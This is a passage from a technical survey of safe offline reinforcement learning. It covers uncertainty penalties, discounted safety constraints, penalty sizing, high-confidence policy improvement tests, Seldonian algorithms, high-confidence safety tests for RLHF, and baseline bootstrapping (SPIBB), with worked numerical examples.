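Pessimism is still central to the theory of offline learning. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it both to estimated models and to Q-learning, which learns the values of actions without a model, and uses a Hoeffding-style penalty for Q-learning. It is less clear that pessimism is needed in practice. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty and maximises the average return over many plausible models, using a policy that adapts to what has happened so far in a run. Across 33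 datasets, it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic algorithms, and it set new records on seven.

An example with two slot machines shows how pessimism can reduce reward. The dataset covers only the first machine, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently large uncertainty penalty makes the algorithm play the first machine forever, even if the second always pays. Without a penalty, the policy tries the second machine briefly and then keeps to the better one. If the second machine is worse, the trial loses only a little reward. But if an unfamiliar action could send a robot out of its safe set, trying it even once could violate the safety constraint.

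### A familiar danger has almost no uncertainty penalty

An uncertainty penalty discourages that kind of trial, but it does nothing about dangers that the data already document. Suppose that a robot has to choose one of two actions. It earns 1 if it stays in the safe set and 0 if it leaves. With λ = 1 and u equal to the 95% Hoeffding margin for each action, the figures are:

| | Familiar action | Unfamiliar action |
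|---|---|---|
| Recorded tries | 10,000 | 10 |
| Tries that left the safe set | 1,000 | 0 |
| Average reward | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 0.014 | 0.429 |
| Penalised value | 0.886 | 0.571 |
| Highest plausible risk of leaving | 11.4% | 42.9% |

A pessimistic algorithm picks the familiar action, which is sensible for return. But if the violation allowance is ε = 0.05, the familiar action is almost certainly too dangerous, and ten tries are far too few to certify the other as safe. A method with a safe-set guarantee would have to rule out both. More data would only reinforce the pessimistic algorithm's choice. After a million tries of the familiar action with the same results, its penalty would fall to 0.0014, but its risk would still be 10%.

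The effect depends on how an algorithm measures uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the typical measure as disagreement among several learned models, which leaves out chance in the environment. The standard deviation in the practical version of MOPO includes chance, so it would penalise the familiar action more. But it measures how varied the outcomes are, not how harmful, so it need not penalise an action that always sends the robot off a ledge. The algorithm in *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) is designed to be averse to bad outcomes from both model uncertainty and chance, but it counts leaving the safe set as a bad outcome only if that reduces the reward.

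### Late violations cost almost nothing

A danger penalty reduces the reward for leaving the safe set, but discounting shrinks the penalty more the later the violation occurs. With γ = 0.95, a violation at step 100 has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so a penalty of 100 lowers the return by only about 0.6. If an action earns an extra reward of 1 now and makes a violation at step 100 certain, the algorithm will take it.

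| Step of the violation | Weight at γ = 0.95 | Cost of a penalty of 100 | Penalty that would cancel an immediate reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 59.9 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 7.7 | 13 |
| 100 | 0.0059 | 0.59 | 169 |
| 200 | 0.000035 | 0.0035 | about 28,500 |

These figures are for a violation that lasts one step. If the robot left the safe set at step 100 and never returned, it would be penalized at every step from then on. The total discounted penalty would be about 11.8, which is more than the extra reward.

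The discounted penalty also mixes up how likely a violation is with how soon it comes. With γ = 0.95, a certain violation at step 100 is penalized as much as a 0.6% chance of one at step 0. Paternain and colleagues point out that this makes sense when runs end at random times, because discounting is equivalent to ending each run at a random time. In this example, a run would have a 5% chance of stopping after each step, so only 0.6% of runs would reach step 100. But a real machine that is still running at step 100 can do as much damage then as at the start.

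With a discount factor closer to 1, penalties shrink more slowly, but they still become negligible. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 lowers the discounted return by 37 if it occurs at step 100, but by only 0.004 if it occurs at step 1,000.

### A discounted condition that holds up to a chosen time

The episodic theorem derives whole-run safety from an average over time, and Paternain and colleagues have a version for discounted averages. It covers only the steps up to a chosen time T. The condition is

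(1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − ε · γᵀ · (1 − γ)

The sum runs over steps from 0 to infinity, and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The proof again uses the probabilities of being unsafe.

1. Since the weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ), the condition means that Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ ∉ S) is at most ε · γᵀ.
2. Dropping the steps after T can only make this sum smaller.
3. Every remaining weight is at least γᵀ. Replacing them all with γᵀ and dividing by it shows that the probabilities of being unsafe at steps 0 to T add up to at most ε.
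4. By the union bound, the run therefore stays safe up to step T with probability at least 1 − ε.

With γ = 0.95, T = 100 and ε = 0.05, the discounted average may fall short of 1 by only 0.05 × 0.0059 × 0.05, or about 0.000015. The episodic theorem would allow a shortfall of about 0.0005 over the same 101 steps, 33 times as much. The discounted limit must be this low because a violation at step 100 hardly affects the average and would otherwise go undetected. This makes the limit much stricter than necessary for earlier violations. A policy that leaves the set for a single step can do so in 5% of runs if that step is step 100, but in only 0.03% of runs if it is step 0.

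The limit soon disappears after step T. A policy could leave the safe set for one step at step 159 in every run, or leave it permanently at step 217, and still meet the condition.

The condition is also hard to check. Showing with 95% confidence that the shortfall is below 0.000015 takes about 200,000 runs without a violation, while 59 such runs are enough to show directly that at least 95% of runs stay safe up to step 100. For T = 100, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 allows a shortfall about twelve times as large, and no other γ allows noticeably more. An operator using the theorem therefore has to decide in advance how long safety must last. The algorithm must also find a policy that meets the condition, and the theorem ensures this only if some policy is extremely safe over an infinite run.

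### Can the right penalty do the same job?

Paternain and colleagues note that varying the penalty weights produces the same trade-offs between reward and safety as varying the required level of safety, because there is no duality gap. Defenders of penalties can therefore argue that the problem is the size of the penalty rather than the method. But the weights reproduce a constraint on the discounted average, so an operator who wants to limit the probability of leaving the set still needs the conversion above. The right weight also depends on the rewards and transition probabilities, which the algorithm doesn't know at the start.

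Even the right weight may not determine the policy, as the icy grid shows. Suppose the operator allows falls in 5% of runs and rewards are undiscounted. The best permitted policy then crosses the ice in half of its runs, for an average reward of 0.45. With a penalty of p for each fall, crossing is worth 0.9 − 0.1p, because 10% of crossings end in the hole, and staying put is worth 0. The robot therefore always crosses if p is below 9, which causes too many falls, and never crosses if p is above 9, so it never reaches the goal. At p = 9, every mixture of crossing and staying put has the same value, so maximizing the penalized reward does not single out the policy that crosses in half of its runs.

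Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove that such cases exist in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of a robot that moves among three places. The robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and should spend the rest in the remaining one. With almost any weights, it spends too little time in at least one required place, and with the optimal weights, every policy is equally good. They expect this to be common because constrained problems often require random choices, whereas a problem with a single reward always has an optimal policy without them.

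They solve this by continuing to adjust the weights after training, while the robot operates. The policy takes the current weights as an input and changes its behaviour accordingly. They prove that the long-run averages then meet the requirements with probability 1. In a test with four regions, each requiring a minimum share of the robot's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met them. On the ice, however, the same approach would alternate between runs with a 10% risk and runs with none, so the risk would meet the limit on average but not in every run.

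If the operator wants no violations at all, a large finite penalty can be enough. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) examines when the best policy under a penalty is also the best safe policy, for systems that start in the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) confirms that the two coincide once the penalty is large enough. It also shows that policies trained with a reward for random choices can't be perfectly safe, but that a large enough penalty brings them within any chosen positive tolerance. An operator can know that such a penalty exists without knowing how large it must be. Discounting increases the required size, because the penalty must deter the system from entering a state where failure is unavoidable, even when the failure comes many steps later.

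Setting a very large penalty weight as a precaution also has drawbacks. For penalties on the amount by which a policy exceeds its constraint, *CSPO* (2026) warns that large weights make gradient estimates noisier and policies overly cautious.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a size for the penalty. They consider tasks without discounting in which every unsafe state ends the run, and they define a safe policy as one that makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible. Their formula for the reward in unsafe states, which they call the Minmax penalty, is

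min( R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D/C )

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. D, the diameter, is the longest expected length of a run, over all starting states and all policies certain to finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. Each pair of policies has a largest difference, over all states, in the probability of ending safely, and C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs.

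The proof compares the ordinary reward a more dangerous policy can gain, which is at most about (R_max − R_min) · D, with its expected loss from unsafe endings. In some state, such a policy raises the probability of an unsafe ending by at least C. If the reward for an unsafe ending is below the Minmax penalty, the expected loss is greater than any possible gain. With ordinary rewards between 0 and 1, a diameter D of 50 steps and a controllability C of 0.01, the reward for an unsafe ending would have to be below −5,000.

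This avoids the problem of late violations, but the minimum risk can be above ε or well below it. On the icy grid, every policy that is certain to finish has at least a 10% chance of falling, measured from the start. The crossing policy therefore counts as safe under this definition, although it violates an allowance of 0.05. In an environment where the risk could be almost zero, the penalty would rule out a policy with a 1% risk that the operator would accept.

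Computing D and C exactly for the formula also requires knowing how every policy behaves from every state, which a learning algorithm doesn't know. Taken literally, the formula gives no finite penalty whenever two different policies are equally safe everywhere, because C is then zero. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this in their main example by counting only the two policies whose differences matter.

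The practical algorithm estimates the penalty by tracking the lowest and highest values it has estimated so far and setting the reward in unsafe states to the lowest minus the highest, which in effect assumes that C is 1. In a grid with lava, where a random action replaced the chosen one a quarter of the time, small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. In a harder version of a Safety Gym navigation task, where any collision ended the run, the learned penalty led to far fewer failures than two constraint-based algorithms with their cost limit set to zero, but also to lower returns. The theorem does not cover the estimated penalty, and neither the theorem nor the algorithm applies to unsafe states that a system can leave.

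## Testing a new policy against the baseline before using it

The penalties described above change how an algorithm searches for a policy. An operator can instead run any search, even one without penalties, and test the resulting policy before using it.

Such a test needs a definition of success. With J(π) again standing for the real value of policy π, let π_b be the baseline policy and π_D the policy that the algorithm returns for dataset D. The algorithm guarantees baseline improvement if

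Pr( J(π_D) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

If the baseline is worth 0.60, the slack ζ is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, at most 5% of datasets can lead to a policy worth less than 0.58. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, call a policy safe if it is at least as good as the baseline, with no slack. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, include the slack but take the probability over environments plausible given a single dataset.

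### A fixed floor

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses a simpler standard. The operator chooses a floor F, and the algorithm may return a policy worth less than F with probability at most δ. This is the same as baseline improvement if F equals J(π_b) − ζ, but the operator seldom knows J(π_b) exactly. In the paper's experiments, F is an estimate of the initial policy's value. If the baseline is worth 0.60 and the estimate is 0.57, a policy worth 0.58 can pass even though it is worse than the baseline.

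A cautious operator could require the lowest plausible value of the new policy to exceed the highest plausible value of the baseline. Petrik and colleagues show that this can reject a policy that is certainly better. In their example, the data leave two possible environments:

| Policy | Value in environment A | Value in environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 |
| First alternative | 3 | 1 |
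| Second alternative | 2 | 2 |
| Each alternative half the time | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The mixture beats the baseline by 0.5 in both environments. It still fails the test, because the test compares its lowest value, 1.5, with the baseline's highest, 2. Even the baseline fails when compared with itself this way. Petrik and colleagues therefore compare the two policies within each environment. But they prove that finding the best policy by this standard is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case.

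### Propose, test, release

The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues has five steps.

1. Put a fifth of the recorded runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search the training set for one candidate policy. Among the policies that seem likely to pass the test, choose the one with the highest predicted value. If there are none, choose the one with the highest predicted lower bound.
3. Estimate the candidate's value from the test set.
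4. Compute a lower confidence bound on that value, which is too high with probability at most δ.
5. Return the candidate if the bound is at least F. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the operator keeps the baseline.

The algorithm makes an error only if the candidate is worth less than F and its lower bound is at least F. The bound is then higher than the true value, which happens with probability at most δ. This proof does not depend on how the algorithm found the candidate.

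However, the probability that a released policy is bad can be much higher than δ. Suppose a poor search produces a policy below the floor for each of 1,000 datasets. With δ = 0.05, the test releases at most about 50 of these policies on average, and all of the released policies are bad.

With few runs, the search tends to find policies that look excellent on the training set and then fail the test. Thomas and colleagues counter this by mixing each policy with the initial one. With equal weights, an action that the initial policy takes with probability 0.4 has a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 in the mixed policy. The algorithm chooses the weights by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training set to check the result.

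### Importance sampling over three steps

The recorded runs come from the baseline, but step 3 needs the value of a different policy. Importance sampling solves this by giving more weight to runs that the candidate would produce more often. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel when one divides the candidate's probability for a run by the baseline's:

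w = [ π(a₁ | s₁)/π_b(a₁ | s₁) ] · [ π(a₂ | s₂)/π_b(a₂ | s₂) ] · …

The average of w times the return is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's value, and the algorithm needs no model of the environment to compute it.

Suppose a robot makes three decisions, each between left and right. The baseline picks each direction half the time, while the candidate goes right with probability 0.8. Each move to the right multiplies the run's weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each move to the left multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A recorded run of right, left, right has a weight of 1.6 × 0.4 × 1.6 = 1.024. If its return was 0.9, it adds 0.922 to the total before averaging. A run of three moves to the right has a weight of 4.096, because the candidate would produce it in 51.2% of runs and the baseline in 12.5%.

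The average weight is always 1, but its variance grows quickly with the number of steps. The average squared factor per step is 0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36, so the variance after T steps is 1.36ᵀ − 1. The last column below shows how many runs are needed to reduce the standard error to 0.1 if every run has a return of 1.

| Steps | Largest weight | Variance of the weight | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
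| 3 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 152 |
| 10 | 110 | 20.6 | 2,065 |
| 50 | 16 billion | 4.8 million | 475 million |

After 50 steps, more than half of the recorded runs have a weight of 0.000014 or less. Almost all of the average comes from runs so rare that the dataset probably contains none of them, so the estimate is usually far too low.

*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) confirms that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. It proposes policies that choose among longer sequences of actions, which leaves fewer decisions to weight. Another idea is to weight each reward only by the decisions made before it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) found that this does not always reduce the variance when runs have a fixed length.

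### Three lower bounds

Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to compute the bound in step 4. They rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so the weighted returns are never negative. The only method that needs no further assumption about their distribution cuts off every weighted return above a limit c. If the n resulting numbers have mean m and standard deviation s, the lower bound is

m − s · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) )

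Cutting off large values at c can only lower the mean, so the lower bound stays valid. A smaller c makes the last term smaller but cuts off more of the large values. With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.034 for c = 4 and 0.95 for c = 110, which is nearly the full range of returns. The algorithm chooses c with a twentieth of the data and computes the bound from the rest.

The second method is Student's t-test, which treats the sample mean as normally distributed. This assumption becomes reasonable with many runs, but a few huge weights can make it inaccurate even in large datasets. The third, the bootstrap, draws 2,000 new samples from the recorded values and uses the spread of their means. Both methods usually give higher bounds, but their error rates can exceed δ. Thomas and colleagues therefore call an algorithm that uses either one "semi-safe".

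One experiment compared the methods on artificial data with a similarly long upper tail, using 20 to 2,000 values and 100,000 trials. At an allowed error rate of 5%, the exact bound was never wrong. The t-test's error rate was below 5% but approached it as the number of values grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout.

### Why every test needs fresh data

The algorithm uses the test set for only one candidate because testing more could increase its error probability. If it tested two candidates on the same data and released any that passed, that probability could be as high as 2δ. With 100 bad candidates, δ = 0.05 and independent errors, the probability that at least one passes could be as high as 99.4%.

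The problem returns when an operator keeps improving a policy. In the incremental version of the algorithm, each round can err with probability up to δ, so by the union bound, the probability of at least one error in k rounds is at most kδ. (The paper prints 2δ, which is correct only for two rounds.) At δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer provides any guarantee.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the total error probability for systems that repeatedly modify themselves. One of their schedules allows the k-th test an error probability of δ/(k(k + 1)), so the total never exceeds δ, however many tests are run. With δ = 0.05, the first test gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045.

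One demonstration tested two proposed updates to an image classifier, each on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images reserved for testing. The first update raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points and passed. The second had gained 0.43 points on the images used to select it but lost 0.016 points in the test, so the system kept the earlier version.

Stricter tests also miss more real improvements. In a simulation with at most 512 observations per test, a modest improvement passed 28.7% of the time at an error level of 0.05, but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter level used for the tenth test. In four other simulated settings, a limit on total error reduced the share of runs that ever accepted a useless change from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. However, nearly all the changes it prevented would have had no effect, and final performance was lower with the limit in every setting.

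Researchers now use similar tests for AI agents that edit their own skills or code. *SAGE* (2026) keeps the current skills unless an edit shows a statistically significant gain, and *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses the "no solution found" outcome. But *TAME* (2026) summarises an analysis by Hu and Tang (2026) in which statistical tests did not lead to better final scores than accepting every apparent improvement.

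### Experiments with the original algorithm

Thomas and colleagues tested their method on a 4×4 grid, on Mountain Car, and on choosing advertisements for website visitors. Mountain Car is a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The advertising task used data from a large company. They allowed a 0.05 probability of error in their confidence guarantee.

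The Mountain Car experiments included 100 trials of the one-off version for each method and dataset size. With 50 recorded runs, the exact bound never allowed a change of policy. With 900 runs it did, and cross-validation reduced the number needed to 400. With 5,000 runs, all three methods led to an optimal policy. In the incremental version, the bootstrap allowed improvements after as few as 50 runs.

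The incremental version also made better use of its data. With 200 runs and either of the two approximate bounds, it reached an average return of 0.70 to 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for the one-off version. The incremental version collects new runs with its improved policies, which makes it easier to evaluate even better policies.

The algorithm wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never in the other two tasks. But the advertising task had only ten trials, so its result is compatible with an error rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. The tests also reused old test data in later rounds, which the proof does not cover after the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues judged the resulting bias small compared with the benefit of a larger test set.

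Laroche and colleagues later compared the method on a 5×5 grid with others, including their own, which copies the baseline's action probabilities wherever data are scarce. Of the settings they tried for high-confidence policy improvement, δ = 0.9 performed best. That setting permits errors on up to nine datasets in ten, so it offers almost no protection.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, generalise the test to constraints that the user defines. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

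Pr( g(π_D) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here g measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when there is too much of it. Setting g to J(π_b) − ζ − J(π) makes baseline improvement the constraint. The user can set several constraints, each with its own δ. If the algorithm lacks enough evidence, it returns "No Solution Found", which always counts as acceptable. An algorithm that relies on an approximation such as the t-test is called "quasi-Seldonian".

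The framework also covers algorithms that make predictions. On data from 43,303 Brazilian students, standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% confidence.

For reinforcement learning, the user scores how undesirable each run is, and the constraint requires that the new policy's average score be no higher than the initial policy's. If a run scores 1 when it leaves the safe set and 0 otherwise, the average score is the probability of leaving the safe set. The algorithm then keeps that probability from rising, but if the initial policy leaves the safe set in 10% of runs, the new policy may too. Keeping the probability below ε would require a constraint that compares it with ε instead of the initial policy's rate.

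Thomas, da Silva and colleagues tested this approach on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before meals, and the constraint was that low blood sugar must not become more common on average. A standard algorithm with a penalty for low blood sugar in its reward still often returned policies that made it more common. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

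### High-confidence tests of language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The prompt serves as the state and the answer as the action, so each run has one step. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply a Seldonian test to the trained model in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*.

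The algorithm first trains a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harmfulness. It then trains a candidate language model to earn a high reward while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a threshold τ. To test the candidate, the algorithm has it answer held-out prompts, scores the answers with the cost model, and uses a t-test to compute an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is above τ, the algorithm returns no solution. The test needs no importance weights because the candidate writes its own answers.

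The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected score from the learned cost model is at most τ. It assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful prompts may become more common after release, or users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

The average cost can be acceptable even when some answers are very harmful. If 99% of answers have a cost of −5 and 1% have a cost of 100, the average is −3.95, well below a threshold of 0. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the method as replacing a constraint on expected cost with a high-confidence guarantee, but the guarantee is still about expected cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead constrains the whole distribution of costs, using a condition called stochastic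 dominance. One distribution dominates another if its chance of exceeding any cost is never higher than the other's.

The cost model is also a weak point. Its training depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so the model would fit the human choices equally well if every score were 10 higher. A threshold of 0 therefore does not by itself mark where people would start to call an answer harmful.

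In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, the algorithm never returned a model that violated the constraint. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would all succeed only 4% of the time. But the trials used training data resampled from the same source, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate also passed the test, so the trials could not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

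Chittepu and colleagues also compared their method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that constrains the average cost but has no final test. In one trial at each threshold, both methods met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only the new method met −9 and −12. GPT-4 then compared the two models' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated the new method's answer more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. For harmlessness, the counts were 46 and 29.

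One can also limit how far a candidate policy departs from a policy known to be safe, instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) cap the ratio of the new policy's probability of any action to the safe policy's, which also keeps the importance weights small. Their algorithm starts from the safe policy and relaxes the cap only while every setting tried so far meets the risk tolerance, because choosing the loosest cap with an acceptable estimated risk would favour settings whose risk had been underestimated.

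The guarantee limits the expected loss, averaged over the data and the new policy's actions. If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, this limits the overall probability of a violation, with no separate δ for the chance that the data are misleading. In a simulated search for useful biological molecules, a moderate limit on risk improved the results because the algorithm wasted fewer trials on infeasible molecules.

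## Keeping the baseline where data are scarce

The tests in the previous section accept or reject a policy as a whole. Suppose a candidate acts better than the baseline in 90 well-recorded states and almost at random in 10 others. It will probably fail the test, and the operator will lose the improvement in the 90 states. An algorithm could instead change the baseline only where the data support a change.

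### Comparing two policies in the same model

Petrik and colleagues turn this idea into an optimisation problem. Let J_M(π) be the value of policy π in model M, and let Ξ be the admissible set of models. They look for the policy that achieves

max over π of min over M in Ξ of [ J_M(π) − J_M(π_b) ]

The expression in brackets is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in one model, and the inner minimum is its advantage in the least favourable model. The paper calls choosing the policy that maximises this minimum "minimising robust baseline regret". The baseline's advantage over itself is 0 in every model, so the best worst-case advantage cannot be negative. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline in the real environment, with no allowance for even a small loss.

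As the previous section showed, a test that compares the new policy's lowest value with the baseline's highest can reject a sure improvement. This happens because the two policies share much of their uncertainty. In another of Petrik and colleagues' examples, every run passes through a poorly understood state worth either 10 or −10. Both policies act identically there, but the new one gains an extra 1 in an earlier, well-understood state, so it is better by 1 in either case. The test would compare −9 with 10 and reject the new policy, and it would do so for any sure gain below 20.

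The shared uncertainty also makes the problem hard to solve. To find the worst model for a single policy, an algorithm can work backwards through the states and pick the worst plausible outcome for each action separately. It cannot do this for the difference between two policies, because an outcome that hurts the new policy in one state may hurt the baseline even more. Which policy it hurts more depends on how often each one reaches that state, which in turn depends on the outcomes chosen elsewhere. Finding the worst model is NP-hard even when the new policy is fixed.

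The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly, because the baseline then has the same value in every admissible model and only the new policy's worst-case value has to be maximised. Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm assumes that the estimated probabilities for the baseline's actions are exact, since the baseline usually collected the data. In a simulation of customers using a website, averaged over 40 runs, the algorithm improved on the baseline even with few samples, when the best policy in the estimated model could be much worse than the baseline. It also did best in most settings of a battery-trading problem, although those averages cover only five runs.

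Laroche and colleagues object that this algorithm has no proof of safety. They also point out that a baseline with some randomness may occasionally take every action in every state. Because the algorithm assumes no error for the baseline's actions, it would then assume no error at all and go back to relying on the estimated model.

Later work applies the same comparison to neural networks. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a policy against a model that adapts to make the policy's advantage over a reference policy as small as the data allow. The reference policy need not be the one that collected the data. The method's objective, given in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), has the same max-min form as the one above. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the approach relative pessimism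 and proves, under its assumptions, that the new policy is no worse than the policy that collected the data, however strong the pessimism. Pessimism about the new policy's value alone gives such a guarantee only for some settings.

### The count threshold

Laroche and colleagues avoid the hard optimisation problem by restricting the policies that the algorithm may choose. They call their method safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not the statistical bootstrap.

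SPIBB builds on an earlier result, which showed that the best policy in the estimated model is nearly the best in the real environment if every state-action pair occurs often enough in the dataset. This condition almost never holds in practice, because a baseline takes some actions very rarely, and even a large dataset may contain only one or two examples of them. SPIBB therefore applies the requirement to each pair separately. The operator sets a count threshold, N∧, and the algorithm may depart from the baseline only at pairs with at least that many observations.

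1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the dataset. The pairs with fewer than N∧ observations form the under-observed set.
2. Starting with the baseline as the current policy, use the estimated model to compute the value of taking each action once and then following the current policy.
3. In each state, give every under-observed action its baseline probability. Give all the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value.
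4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy stops changing.

The result is the best policy in the estimated model among those that copy the baseline at under-observed pairs. The table shows step 3 for a single state, using action values and baseline probabilities from an example by Laroche and colleagues. Suppose the dataset contains 40 visits to this state and N∧ is 10.

| Action | Recorded tries | Baseline probability | Estimated value | SPIBB probability | Probability in the looser variant |
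|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second | 16 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 12 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Fourth | 8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The fourth action looks best, but eight tries are too few, so its probability stays at 0.2. The first action looks worst, and its probability stays at 0.1 for the same reason. The second and third actions have enough tries, and their combined probability of 0.7 goes to the third. The state's estimated value rises from 2.6 under the baseline to 3.0. An algorithm without a threshold would always take the fourth action and estimate the state's value at 4.

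The last column shows a variant that can lower the probability of an under-observed action but not raise it. It drops the first action and reaches an estimated value of 3.2. Laroche and colleagues have no safety guarantee for this variant, since an action may look bad after four tries only by chance.

### Why copying the baseline limits the error

Suppose each action in this state either succeeds (worth 1) or fails (worth 0). After four tries, the 95% Hoeffding margin for the first action's success probability is 0.68. For a policy that always takes this action, the estimate of the state's value could be off by the full 0.68. The baseline takes it only a tenth of the time, so the error changes the average for the state by at most 0.07. A policy that copies the baseline has the same small error in the same direction, so much of it cancels when we subtract one policy's value from the other's.

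The cancellation is only partial because the new policy may reach the state more often than the baseline does. The proof by Laroche and colleagues handles this by grouping the actions in each run into longer moves. A move begins with a well-observed action and continues through any under-observed actions, taken with the baseline's probabilities, until the policy next chooses a well-observed action. The baseline and every policy that SPIBB may return choose among these moves. Because the baseline collected the data, the dataset contains at least N∧ examples of each move.

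1. The proof treats the moves like single recorded actions and bounds the total error in the estimated probabilities of their outcomes. With |S| states and |A| actions, all these errors are at most e with probability at least 1 − δ, where

e = √( (2/N∧) · ln( 2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ ) )

2. These errors add up over a run. If no value is larger in size than V_max, the estimated value Ĵ(π) of any permitted policy differs from its real value J(π) by at most 2e · V_max/(1 − γ).
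3. The new policy, π_new, may therefore be worse than its estimate by this amount, and the baseline may be better than its estimate by the same amount.
4. Subtracting one from the other gives

J(π_new) − J(π_b) ≥ Ĵ(π_new) − Ĵ(π_b) − 4e · V_max/(1 − γ)

The baseline guarantee thus holds with the improvement slack

ζ = 4e · V_max/(1 − γ) − [ Ĵ(π_new) − Ĵ(π_b) ]

The bracket cannot be negative, because the baseline is one of the permitted policies and the new policy has the highest estimated value among them. If the error term is 0.05 and the estimated gain is 0.08, ζ is −0.03, which certifies that the new policy is better by at least 0.03. Raising the threshold N∧ shrinks the error term but leaves the algorithm fewer pairs to change. If the threshold is high enough, the algorithm returns the baseline itself. The thresholds of about 5 to 20 that work well in experiments are far too low for the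 theorem to give a useful ζ.

The guarantee covers only return, so SPIBB may copy a baseline's dangerous behavior along with its useful behavior. Galesloot and colleagues therefore combine SPIBB with a shield, which removes actions that are too likely to lead to a safety violation.

### Results on grids and in a helicopter simulator

Laroche and colleagues first tested SPIBB on a 5×5 grid where a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner. The robot moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time, to each side 10% of the time and backwards 5% of the time. The baseline policy has a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times, generating new datasets of 10 to 10,000 runs and computing the true value of each resulting policy. They report the average over all policies and over the worst 1%, which shows how badly an algorithm can perform with an unlucky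 dataset.

The best policy in the estimated model beat the baseline on average, but it fairly often performed catastrophically, sometimes even with very large datasets. A method that maximised worst-case value without comparing it with the baseline's did even worse. Its robot stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal.

Subtracting a penalty of κ/√n from the reward, where n is the number of observations of a state-action pair, worked very well on average with κ = 0.003. With κ = 0.004 the robot avoided approaching the goal, and with κ = 0.002 the penalty made almost no difference. Even the best setting produced some very bad policies from small datasets.

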